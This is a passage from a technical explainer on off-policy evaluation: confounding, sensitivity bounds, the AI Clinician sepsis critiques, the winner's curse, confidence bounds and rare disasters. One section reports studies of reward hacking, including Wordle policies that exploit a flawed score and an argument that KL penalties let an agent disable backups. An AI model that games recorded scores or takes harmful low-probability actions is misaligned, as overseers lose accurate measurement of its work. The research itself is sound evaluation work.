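Another approach looks for logged responses that mean nearly the same as the new ones. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, start with human labels gᵢ for n responses from an old model, N unlabeled responses from a new model, and a cheap evaluator ĝ that can score both. Their estimator is

V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ·(gᵢ − ĝ(zᵢ)),

where z̃ⱼ is a new prompt and response and zᵢ is a logged one. This has the same form as a doubly robust estimator, but the weights come from distances between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The method chooses weights that make the logged responses resemble the new ones as closely as possible, at the lowest total cost of moving one collection onto the other. This is an optimal transport problem.

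Since the weights are free to vary, the plan with the smallest total distance matches each new response to its nearest logged neighbor, and wᵢ is the share of new responses matched to logged response i. This amounts to assuming that the evaluator makes the same error on a new response as on the most similar logged one. In practice, the researchers smooth the matching so that several neighbors can contribute.

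They tested the method on two collections of human preferences, using it to estimate how often people preferred a model's response to an opponent's. The evaluator combined several models with fewer than 15 billion parameters each. The table shows the average absolute error over ten repetitions. Prediction-powered inference uses the same formula as OTROPE but gives every logged response equal weight.

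| Method | RewardBench 2, mixed policy | RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

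OTROPE had the lowest error in every column and beat a single judge with 671 billion parameters. Its advantage for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be chance, because OTROPE's error there had a standard deviation of 0.077 between repetitions. Token probabilities weren't available, so importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator used ratios estimated by a classifier. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with simple word frequencies, the doubly robust estimator tied with OTROPE in one of four comparisons and beat it in another.

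Both parts of the estimator contributed. For the mixed policy, which combined Claude's responses with human ones, the error was 0.256 with the evaluator alone and 0.258 with the reweighted human labels alone.

The guarantee for the matching mainly assumes that every new response has logged responses close to it in meaning once the log is large enough, and that the evaluator's error changes smoothly with meaning. The log may also have to be very large, because halving the matching error can take about 1,000 times as many labels if the responses vary in ten independent ways. If the evaluator is accurate on its own, the estimate is reliable even when the matching is poor.

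The smoothness assumption is plausible for chat responses, where a small change in wording seldom changes how much people like the answer. It is less plausible for commands. Many command-line tools have a "dry run" option that shows what a command would do without doing it. A command may have nearly the same embedding with and without that option, so an evaluator that is right about one version can be badly wrong about the other. Xiang and colleagues tested only single responses to prompts and left multi-turn interactions to future work.

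## Missing information in the log and policies selected for their estimates

The estimate of 0.88 for the bolder ticket agent depends on the old agent having chosen between A and B at random. Suppose instead that half the tickets were hard, and that the old agent could recognize them from attachments the company didn't save. It applied its own fix (B) to one in five easy tickets and to none of the hard ones. Humans (A) solved 80 percent of each kind. The log would look the same as before, with 720 successes on 900 A tickets and 90 successes on 100 B tickets.

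### The same log with a lower true value

If B would succeed on 90 percent of easy tickets but only 30 percent of hard ones, its average success rate is 0.6. The bolder agent would choose B 80 percent of the time on both kinds, so its true value is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64.

The estimators still give 0.88. The company would release the new agent expecting it to beat the current success rate of 81 percent, but would get a much lower rate.

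None of the usual checks would reveal this. The weights still average 1, the effective sample size is still 155, and importance sampling, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator all agree. More tickets would only make the wrong estimate more precise. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) points out that neither importance weights nor an outcome model can correct for a hidden cause. Both can match the log perfectly here, because B's overall propensity is 0.1 and its logged success rate is 0.9.

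If the company had saved the attachments, it would have seen that B has no support on hard tickets and that the value could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.92. That range contains the true value but is too wide to justify a release.

### How much hidden information would change the answer

If hidden information can influence the choice without limit, the log says little about the new policy. Sensitivity analysis therefore assumes a limit and calculates the range of values consistent with it. Namkoong and colleagues extend a limit that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed for single decisions. Let u and u′ be two possible values of the hidden information. For any two actions a and a′,

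[ μ(a | x, u) / μ(a′ | x, u) ] ÷ [ μ(a | x, u′) / μ(a′ | x, u′) ] ≤ Γ.

Hidden information can change the odds of choosing one action over another by a factor of at most Γ. When Γ = 1, it has no influence on those odds.

In the ticket example, B succeeded nine times for every failure. If Γ = 2, its success odds on the tickets that went to humans are at least 9/2 to 1, a success rate of 0.818. B's average success rate over all tickets is therefore at least 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.818 = 0.826. The same reasoning gives at least 0.787 for A, so the bolder agent's value is at least 0.2 × 0.787 + 0.8 × 0.826 = 0.818. The table shows how the range grows with Γ, ignoring sampling error.

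| Γ | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| No limit | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The lower bound reaches the current agent's 0.81 at Γ ≈ 2.15, a threshold statisticians call the design sensitivity. The conclusion that the new agent is better holds only if hidden information changes the odds by less than this factor.

A cruder bound divides every weighted success by Γ, which gives 0.88/Γ and falls to 0.81 at Γ ≈ 1.09. It is so pessimistic because it assumes hidden information can make every kind of logged outcome too common at once. Namkoong and colleagues avoid this with a regression that penalizes overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates. For B with Γ = 2, the best constant prediction f satisfies 0.9·(1 − f) = 2 × 0.1·f, which gives the same 0.818. The regression also works when the situation varies from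 case to case.

Γ can't be determined from the log, so the analyst has to choose it from knowledge of how people or systems made the decisions. In the ticket example, Γ is infinite because the agent never chose B on a hard ticket. An analyst who thought Γ = 5 was cautious would report a lower bound of 0.69, which is still above the true value of 0.64.

### Confounding over several steps

Small hidden influences add up when they affect every decision. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin flip decides the outcome and the actions have no effect. With Γ = 2, the coin moves the probability of action 1 only from 41 to 59 percent at each step. But after ten steps, logged trajectories with action 1 at every step succeeded 32 times for every failure. Off-policy evaluation would estimate a success rate of 97 percent for always choosing action 1 and 3 percent for never choosing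 it, although both policies would succeed half the time.

Their more useful bounds therefore assume that hidden information affects only one known decision. They argue that this is plausible for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where an unrecorded illness may influence whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival but later treatment follows standard protocols. In a sepsis simulator, they compared giving antibiotics at the start with withholding them. These bounds supported giving antibiotics up to Γ = 5.6, and the crude bounds only up to 1.75. Even with this assumption, estimation was difficult beyond about ten steps because the policies overlapped too little. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses tasks with no fixed end.

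If an agent's choice depends only on logged information and a random draw with known probabilities, there is no unmeasured confounding, so Γ = 1. For a language-model agent, this requires saving everything it read, because a summary may omit the sentence that changed its choice. Human approval can reintroduce confounding. If a reviewer blocks some commands because of something a colleague told her that is not in the log, the executed commands are the ones she considered safe, and their success rate is a poor guide to what the blocked ones would have done.

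### The AI Clinician

The best-known warning comes from intensive care. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used hospital records to learn a treatment policy. The system grouped patients into 750 states and chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. Survival scored +100 and death −100. Off-policy estimates put the learned policy's average score far above the clinicians'.

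*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), by a group that included three of the same researchers, had already described what could go wrong. The group learned a sepsis policy from the same database. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, only 25 on average had received the recommended treatment at every step, so the importance sampling estimates depended on those 25. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

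The errors were visible in the estimates themselves. Self-normalized per-decision importance sampling ranked never treating anyone as the best policy, because the only patients who counted towards that policy's estimate were those whom doctors had left untreated, and they were less ill to begin with. The learned model of the environment gave its own policy a value of about 70, although saving every patient would be worth only about 50 after discounting for a typical stay.

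Gottesman and colleagues also examined a popular informal check, which plots mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two doses matched, as it would be if the policy were good, but the plots had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most recommended doses were so small that the gap mainly measured how much the patient had received, and sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

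Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the published system in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In the system's own results, a policy of giving no drugs outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 models the team had built. Jeter and colleagues then tried to reproduce the method. The best policy they learned had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to about 30 percent mortality in a group where 40 percent had died. Yet for one patient it recommended no treatment for much of a long period of dangerously low blood pressure.

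They blame importance sampling, which ignores a patient's death if the learned policy would have treated that patient differently. A policy could then score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases. This explanation is incomplete. If there were enough data and the states captured how ill each patient was, the remaining patients in a state would fairly represent those left out. A policy can benefit from such disagreement when a state mixes sicker and healthier patients, or when few patients remain whose treatment matched the policy. The four-hour intervals made such mixing likely, because a patient's blood pressure could collapse, respond to a drug and recover within one interval. The record would then show a drug given at normal pressure.

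The reproduction used one-hour intervals and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, so it doesn't show what the published policy would have recommended to the original patients. The two critiques show that the AI Clinician's estimated advantage was weak evidence that it would treat patients better than doctors do, but they don't show that it would treat them worse. Komorowski and colleagues published a longer account of their method in March 2019.

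Later work has not settled the question. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) introduced "AI Clinician II" and again used off-policy estimates to conclude that the new version was better than both the doctors and the first version. It capped trajectory weights at ten billion, which is too high to limit them much. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) warns that an estimate for doctors can be too low if it assumes they choose at random among the treatments recorded for a state. Doctors may get better results than random choice would by using information missing from the record. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that newer sepsis systems also rely on off-policy evaluation, and concludes that reliable benchmarks "remain elusive".

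### When the world changes after the log ends

Even a log without confounding can be out of date. Suppose a software update lowers the success rate of B, the agent's own fix, from 0.9 to 0.7. The bolder agent's value falls from 0.88 to 0.72, but an estimate from the old log stays at 0.88. Monitoring the current agent would barely reveal the change, because that agent seldom chooses B. Its success rate falls only from 0.81 to 0.79, a drop that chance could easily produce in 1,000 tickets.

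If only the mix of tickets has changed, the analyst can reweight the old records to match the new mix, provided the log contains the relevant features. If the actions themselves now work differently, only newer records help. The latest 100 tickets would include about ten examples of B, so the standard error of its success rate would be about 14 percentage points. In Li's tool-call tests, the doubly robust correction used newer records to repair an outdated outcome model.

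The new policy may also cause the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studies people who change their own details to get a better decision. (The "agents" are people, not AI systems.) In its example, a bank rejects an applicant, suggests several changes, and tells her how likely approval would be after each. She then makes the change with the largest gain in approval probability after subtracting its cost to her, or does nothing.

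Suppose paying off a debt would raise an applicant's chance of approval from 0.4 to 0.7. She pays it off if her cost, on the same scale, is less than the gain of 0.3. If a new policy raised the chance after paying to 0.9, people whose costs lie between 0.3 and 0.5 would pay too. The log shows these people with their debts unpaid, so an ordinary estimate would evaluate the new policy on the wrong population.

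Vo and colleagues use the log to estimate how the effort of changing their details varies between people, predict who would respond to the new policy, and use those predictions in a doubly robust estimator. The bank must have recorded each applicant's details before any change. If it had published its rules in advance, applicants with different starting points could have arrived with identical details, and the bank couldn't have told them apart. The method also assumes that people consider only the suggested changes, that the bank knows the relative effort each change takes, and that individual sensitivity to that effort follows a log-normal distribution.

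Customers of the ticket company could respond similarly. If they learned that the bolder agent immediately fixes anything marked "urgent", many might start marking routine tickets urgent, and the cautious agent's log would contain few such tickets.

### Picking the highest estimate

When a policy is chosen because it has the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if the estimator is unbiased. This is called the winner's curse. Suppose the company tests 100 equally good versions of its agent, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average. If every version has a true success rate of 0.88 and a standard error of 2.4 points, the winner's estimate will average about 0.94. The average excess is about 1.5 standard errors with ten versions and about 3.2 with 1,000.

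Estimates from one log usually share some of their errors, which makes the excess smaller. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half as large.

Selection also favors the policies that the log has the least information about. Suppose 50 cautious versions have estimates with standard errors of 1 point, 50 bold ones have estimates with standard errors of 7 points, and all 100 have a true value of 0.81. The highest estimate will average 0.83 among the cautious versions and 0.97 among the bold ones. The company will nearly always pick a bold version, although it is no better and its estimate is much less reliable.

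An algorithm that optimizes a policy against the estimates goes further, because it can combine favorable errors from many situations. Suppose the tickets fall into 50 categories with two B tickets in each, and both actions really succeed 80 percent of the time everywhere. The algorithm chooses B wherever both B tickets succeeded, which happens in about 64 percent of categories, and A elsewhere. Taking A's rate as known, the estimated value is

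0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.93,

while the true value is 0.80. Gottesman and colleagues saw a harmful version of this. Their learned policies tended to give the sickest patients minimal treatment, because the log showed that aggressive treatment often ended in death and had almost no examples of the alternative.

### Fresh data and penalties for uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to choose the policy with one set of records and evaluate it with another. In the example with 50 categories, a fresh log would give the optimized policy an average estimate of 0.80. This corrects the estimate, but the policy may still have been a poor choice. The fresh records also become less useful with repeated use, because if the company keeps changing the agent until it does well on them, they become part of the selection.

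Fresh records from the same source share its other faults. If the company split the confounded ticket log in half, both halves would give about 0.88. Data from another source is a stronger test, but it can reveal only the errors that differ between the two sources. Komorowski and colleagues validated the AI Clinician on a separate collection of hospital records, which guards against choosing a policy that scored well on the first collection by chance, but not against bias from doctors in both collections acting on symptoms that nobody recorded.

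Another remedy is to rank policies by their estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty. With a penalty of two standard errors, the best bold version in the example above scores 0.83 on average and the best cautious one 0.81, so the company would still tend to pick a bold one. With three standard errors, the averages are 0.76 and 0.80, so it would tend to pick a cautious one. The penalty therefore has to grow with the number of candidates, and so does the margin in any statistical lower bound.

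A large penalty can rule out real improvements. In the original, unconfounded example, the bolder agent is better, but subtracting three self-normalized standard errors lowers its score from 0.88 to 0.808, just below the current agent's 0.81. The penalty also covers only the uncertainty that the standard error measures, and confounding and drift can bias an estimate without increasing its standard error.

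### Policies that game the recorded score

Fresh data doesn't help if the logged score measures the wrong thing. In reward hacking, a policy raises the measured score while doing worse at the real task, so even an accurate estimate of that score would make the policy look better than it is.

An unreviewed LessWrong post from August 2026, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, tested whether off-policy diagnostics could at least flag such policies. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, played the word-guessing game Wordle with a list of 156 words, which allowed the author to calculate exact importance weights. The flawed score gave more credit for right letters in the wrong place than in the right place. The real measure rewarded solving the game quickly.

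Seven attempts to train a hacker by reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained hackers on examples from a program written to exploit the flawed score. The subtlest one solved 64.5 percent of games, up from 53 percent for the model it started from, so a company that tracked only the solve rate would have promoted it. But its real score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it took longer.

The log contained 2,000 games played by a well-behaved policy that chose a random word 15 percent of the time. For each policy, the table compares the self-normalized estimate with the flawed score the policy earned when run. "Rare choices" is the share of a policy's actions that the logging policy would take almost only when choosing at random.

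| Policy | Score when run | Estimate | Effective sample size | Rare choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397 | 64% | 5% |
| Worse at both measures | 0.355 | 0.365 | 12% | 12% |
| Better at both measures | 0.492 | 0.492 | 3% | 1% |
| Hacker, subtle | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0% | 15% |
| Hacker, mild training | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0% | 16% |
| Hacker, destructive | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0% | 15% |

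A low effective sample size shows that a policy has moved away from the log, whatever the reason, so it can't reliably identify hackers. It was zero to two decimal places for all three hackers, but the policy that had genuinely improved also fell below the 5 percent threshold the author had set in advance, while the policy that had become worse at both measures passed.

To distinguish the effects of hacking from those of distance from the logging policy, the author compared the subtle hacker with a harmless policy whose weights had similar variance. Four of six diagnostics leaned towards the hacker, but none passed a test, also set in advance, of whether it tracked the gap between the flawed and real scores rather than that distance. Identifying a hacker still required running the policy and measuring its real score.

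The share of rare choices separated the harmless policies from the others. The author proposes using it only to decide which policies to test first, and notes that the pattern could fail for a hacker that uses ordinary actions or a good policy with unusual preferences. The test included neither. The off-policy results come from one random seed, and all the hackers exploited the same scoring flaw.

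The project's own results also included a small case of the winner's curse. Another hacker passed certification while its real score appeared to fall by 0.051. But two repetitions of the same recipe gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the result.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Keeping the new policy close to a trusted one makes the weights moderate and the estimates more reliable, so it's tempting to treat closeness as a safety measure too. Developers often train language models with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base model,

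KL = E_π[ log( π(a | x) / μ(a | x) ) ],

where μ is now the base model. This is the average logarithm of the importance weight under the new policy.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail when the base model is a prediction of what a trusted policy would do. In unfamiliar situations, a good predictor is uncertain and gives some probability to actions that the trusted policy would never take. Suppose it gives a 1 percent probability to disabling the backups. An agent that always disables them in that situation incurs a penalty of log 100, or about 4.6. It would incur the same penalty for always opening a message with an unusual greeting that also had a 1 percent probability. The penalty depends on how improbable an action is under the base model, not on how harmful it is, and an agent will take a harmful action if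 the reward outweighs the penalty.

Their argument is mainly theoretical. They say current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, though their experiment training a language model gave some evidence that it matters in practice. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem, in which conservative training on logged data amplified reward hacking when reasoning models later continued learning online.

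Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". The imitator would ask for help when uncertain what the trusted policy would do, instead of spreading probability over the possibilities. They prove limits on how far such a system can depart from trusted behavior, but running it exactly is computationally intractable, so a practical version would have to approximate it.

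## Confidence bounds and rare catastrophes

Suppose the ticket log has no hidden confounding and the company is considering only one new agent. The estimate of 0.88 is then unbiased, but its lead over the current agent's 0.81 could still be due to chance. High-confidence off-policy evaluation replaces the estimate with a lower bound, and the company releases the new agent only if that bound exceeds the current agent's value.

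### How much a bound subtracts

A 95 percent lower bound comes from a procedure that gives too high a number for at most 5 percent of the logs that chance might produce. The simplest such procedure uses Hoeffding's inequality:

V(π) ≥ V̂ − b·√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the permitted error rate and b is the largest possible value of w·Y. For the tickets, b is 8, so the bound subtracts 8 × √(2.996/2,000) = 0.31 from 0.88. The result, 0.57, is far below 0.81, so the company would keep the current agent even if the new one really is better.

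Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the weighted outcomes, as if they could all lie at its extremes. The *empirical Bernstein* bound also uses their sample variance, s²:

V(π) ≥ V̂ − √( 2s²·ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The range b now matters much less in a large log, because the bound divides it by n instead of √n. Two approximate methods don't use b. A t-test assumes that the average weighted outcome is roughly normally distributed. The bootstrap draws new logs at random from the records of the real one, computes the estimate for each, and takes roughly the fifth percentile of those estimates as the lower bound. It assumes that the log resembles the population it came from.

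| Method | Assumption beyond independent records | Bound from 1,000 tickets | Tickets needed to reach 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Known range | 0.57 | 20,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Known range | 0.62 | 9,400 |
| t-test | Average is roughly normal | 0.76 | 2,800 |
| Bootstrap, corrected for skew | Log resembles the population | 0.77 | 2,600 |

The last column assumes that the logged frequencies stay the same and that the current agent's value is exactly 0.81. None of the four methods certifies the new agent with 1,000 tickets. A better estimator helps more than a better bound here. With the same normal approximation, the lower bound is 0.84 for the self-normalized estimate and 0.83 for the doubly robust one, so both pass. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so analysts use normal approximations instead.

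### Long tasks and capped weights

With many steps, b becomes extremely large. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example from Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task, with 20 steps and 100,000 trajectories. Outcomes lay between 0 and 1, and the estimate was 0.191. The largest weighted outcome in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one, b, was over a billion. The Hoeffding lower bound was −5,831,000, and the empirical Bernstein lower bound was −129,703.

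They solve this by capping every weighted outcome at some limit c before applying the empirical Bernstein bound, so the formula contains c instead of b. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the real one. They use a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. In the Mountain Car example, the best cap was around 100 and the bound was 0.154. The bound remains valid when the log lacks some actions, provided outcomes can't be negative.

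Capping doesn't help with the tickets, where the large weighted outcomes make up most of the estimate. It also can't reduce the amount of data needed to detect a small improvement. In a simulator built from a large company's advertising records, a new policy averaged 0.086 clicks per user and the old one averaged 0.0765. It took two million trajectories to show with 95 percent confidence that the new policy was better. A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect that many in about a week, but few operators of AI agents could.

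When actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, the weights may have no upper limit. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) therefore uses a bound that requires only a finite variance.

### Testing a policy before release

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same three researchers, builds the deployment rule into a learning algorithm. The algorithm uses a fifth of the log to find one promising policy and the rest to test it. If the lower bound from the test data is too low, it returns no policy. Testing only one candidate avoids the winner's curse. A company that tests several needs a wider margin, such as the one given by the union bound in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020).

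Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the bound on artificial data with a heavy upper tail, like that of importance-weighted outcomes. They repeated the test 100,000 times, with samples of 20 to 2,000 records. The capped bound was never too high. The t-test bound was too high less often than the permitted 5 percent in small samples and approached 5 percent in large ones. The bootstrap bound stayed near 5 percent at every sample size. On Mountain Car, the capped bound allowed an improvement with 900 trajectories. In a version of the algorithm that kept collecting data, the bootstrap needed as few as 50. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that bootstrapping usually reduces the data needed by about a factor of ten.

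These results depend on whether the rare weighted outcomes are very high or very low. A small log usually misses very high ones, so the estimate and the lower bound both come out low, which is cautious. If the rare outcomes are large losses, missing them can make a bootstrap lower bound far too high.

### Approximate bounds for offline agents

In *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024) tested bootstrap bounds on agents that learned entirely from logs. After each round of training, they computed a lower bound on each agent's value from fresh records and checked whether it exceeded the logging policy's value. The estimators weren't given the logging policy's probabilities, so they used estimates from a fitted model.

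On Mountain Car, with 280 test trajectories per round, the choice of estimator determined whether the evaluation detected an improvement. Two of the learning methods produced agents that outperformed the logging policy, but self-normalized importance sampling never detected this in ten rounds. For one of these methods, bounds based on a learned environment model and on the weighted doubly robust estimator both detected the improvement by the fourth round. Importance sampling also failed on a second task, balancing a pendulum. Its bounds were closest to the true values when the agent imitated the log, because the agent's policy was then similar to the logging policy.

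The order changed with real records of sepsis patients. The learned environment model couldn't reproduce how patients' conditions developed, and its bound never showed the learned policy improving. The importance sampling bound rose during training but stayed below the doctors' average, which the doubly robust bound eventually exceeded. Nobody ran the policy, so we can't tell which bound was right. Abdelwahed and colleagues also reused one test set for all 20 rounds, which they acknowledge weakens the stated confidence.

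They conclude that such bounds are a reliable way to evaluate offline agents, but the sepsis result is weak evidence for that. Bootstrapping measures how much an estimate varies between samples. If the environment model is wrong in the same way in every sample, or doctors acted on information missing from the records, the bound can be narrow and still wrong.

### Falling back on logged behavior

*Safe policy improvement* avoids some of these problems by restricting which policies an algorithm may propose. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced a method called SPIBB, which changes the logged behavior only where there is enough data:

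1. Count how often each action appears in each situation.
2. If an action appears fewer than N times in a situation, give it the same probability as the logging policy did.
3. Give the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear at least N times.

Suppose the log has 100 tickets of one kind. The agent sent 60 to a human, who solved 70 percent of them, and applied its own fix to 35, with 80 percent success. It restarted the server for the other five, which worked every time. An ordinary learning algorithm would always restart the server, based on only five records. With N = 10, SPIBB keeps restarts at their logged rate of 5 percent and applies the agent's own fix to the other 95 percent.

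Laroche and colleagues tested this in a five-by-five grid where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. They generated 100,000 datasets and looked at the worst 1 percent of the resulting policies. On average, ordinary learning improved on the logging policy, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets, because some actions appeared only once or twice. SPIBB was close to safe with a low threshold and safe with a threshold of N = 20. A variant that is also allowed to reduce the probability of a rarely logged action did better, although it has no guarantee. When the logging policy was poor and almost random, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and ordinary learning did better.

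A theorem bounds how much worse a SPIBB policy can be than the logging policy, but the bound is very loose. For the grid, the theorem limits the loss to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, before counting any estimated gain, only if the threshold is more than 30 million records per action and situation. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20, so their good results don't follow from the theorem.

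Later versions relax some of the requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the logging policy from the data and reports little loss of performance. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) allows small changes to rarely logged actions, where the original allowed none. The main obstacle for a language-model agent is the first step, counting, because its transcripts almost never recur and nearly every count would be one. Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with a measure of similarity in a helicopter simulator, where distance between situations is easy to define. Like disagreement fallback, SPIBB keeps the risks of the policy it falls back on.

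### Zero disasters in the log

Suppose neither action caused a disaster, such as permanent loss of a customer's data, in any of the 1,000 tickets. To estimate the bolder agent's disaster rate, the analyst scores a disaster as 1 and everything else as 0. Every weighted outcome is then zero, so importance sampling gives a rate of zero with a standard error of zero. The bootstrap gives the same answer because it can only resample records already in the log.

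The data are consistent with a substantial risk. If B causes a disaster with probability p, the chance of 100 uses without one is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.03, so a 95 percent upper bound on B's disaster rate is about 3 percent. The bolder agent chooses B 80 percent of the time, so its disaster rate could be as high as about 2.4 percent even if A is harmless.

If n trials are all clean, the upper bound on the disaster rate is about 3/n. Showing that B causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 clean uses of B. The logging agent chooses B on one ticket in ten, so the company would need 300,000 tickets. Running the agent being evaluated on 30,000 tickets instead would mean taking the risk 30,000 times. If one disaster occurs during the trials, the number needed rises to about 47,000. The calculation also assumes that future tickets resemble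 past ones, but disasters may come from unusual conditions that the trials didn't include.

Most tests are much smaller than this. Only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved in incidents, so a random sample of 1,000 would have missed all six about 96 percent of the time.

Giving disasters a very low score doesn't solve the problem. If a disaster scores −100 and occurs once in 10,000 tickets, it lowers the average outcome by only 0.01, less than half the standard error of the self-normalized estimate. The score does affect the Hoeffding bound, because it widens the range of the weighted outcomes from 8 to 808. The bound then subtracts 31 instead of 0.31, which is correct but too large to be useful for a decision.

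### Estimating the whole distribution

An average can't distinguish an agent that often fails slightly from one that rarely fails badly. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the entire distribution of outcomes instead. For any level y, the estimated probability of an outcome of y or worse is

F̂(y) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ·1{Yᵢ ≤ y},

where 1{Yᵢ ≤ y} is 1 if the logged outcome is at most y and 0 otherwise. The same weights that correct an average therefore correct the whole distribution. From it an analyst can calculate the median, the variance or the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share α of outcomes.

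Suppose two of the ten unsolved B tickets had caused an outage scored −10. Each has a weight of 8, so the bolder agent's estimated outage rate is 16/1,000, or 1.6 percent. The average outcome falls from 0.88 to 0.72. The 5 percent CVaR is −3.2, because outages make up 1.6 percentage points of the worst 5 percent and the rest are ordinary failures scored zero. Each outage in the log lowers the CVaR by 1.6, so a third would bring it to −4.8.

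To get confidence bounds, Chandak and colleagues bound F at several chosen levels, then fill in the levels between using the fact that F never decreases. This gives a band that contains the whole true distribution with, say, 95 percent probability. The lower bound on any measure is its lowest value among the distributions inside the band, and the bounds for all measures hold at once because they come from the same band. In tests that included a diabetes simulator, the estimates were accurate, and the bounds on the average were often almost as good as bounds designed specifically for it. Bounds on variance and CVaR took more data to narrow than bounds on the median because they depend on the tails. The method has the usual limitations of importance sampling, including high variance on long tasks.

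If the log contains no disasters, the estimated distribution gives them a probability of zero, as ordinary importance sampling does, but the confidence band includes the possibility that they occur. With 1,000 tickets, the empirical Bernstein bound would allow a disaster rate as high as 6.9 percent. The worst 5 percent of outcomes could then all be disasters, so if each scores −100, the lower bound on the 5 percent CVaR is −100.

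Chandak and colleagues also widen the band by a margin ε when the distribution may have changed since the log ended. If a disaster has a rate of one in 10,000, even a margin of one percentage point is 100 times that rate.

### Intervals for a single outcome

Conformal prediction gives an interval for the next outcome rather than for an average, which is closer to the overseer's question. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2025) adapts it to logged decisions. Suppose a model predicts how long a ticket will take under the new agent. The analyst compares the model's predictions with the real times on separate logged tickets, then reweights the errors to reflect the new agent's choices. If 90 percent of the reweighted errors are below 40 minutes, the interval for the next ticket is its predicted time plus or minus 40 minutes.

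The method doesn't need accurate predictions, since poor ones only make the interval wider. Taufiq notes that the interval can also vary with the details of the case, whereas one derived from Chandak and colleagues' distribution is the same for every case and may be too wide to help. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the weights are. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the approach to sequences of actions and proves that when the weights are estimates, the guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − Δ, where Δ measures the error in the weights.

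A 90 percent interval may miss one outcome in ten, and the disasters may be among those it misses. The guarantee is also an average over cases, so the intervals could fail much more often on one dangerous type of ticket. An interval that misses at most one outcome in 10,000 needs about 10,000 calibration records, even when all weights are equal. With fewer records, the only valid interval is one that covers every possible outcome.

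### Looking for failures where they are likely

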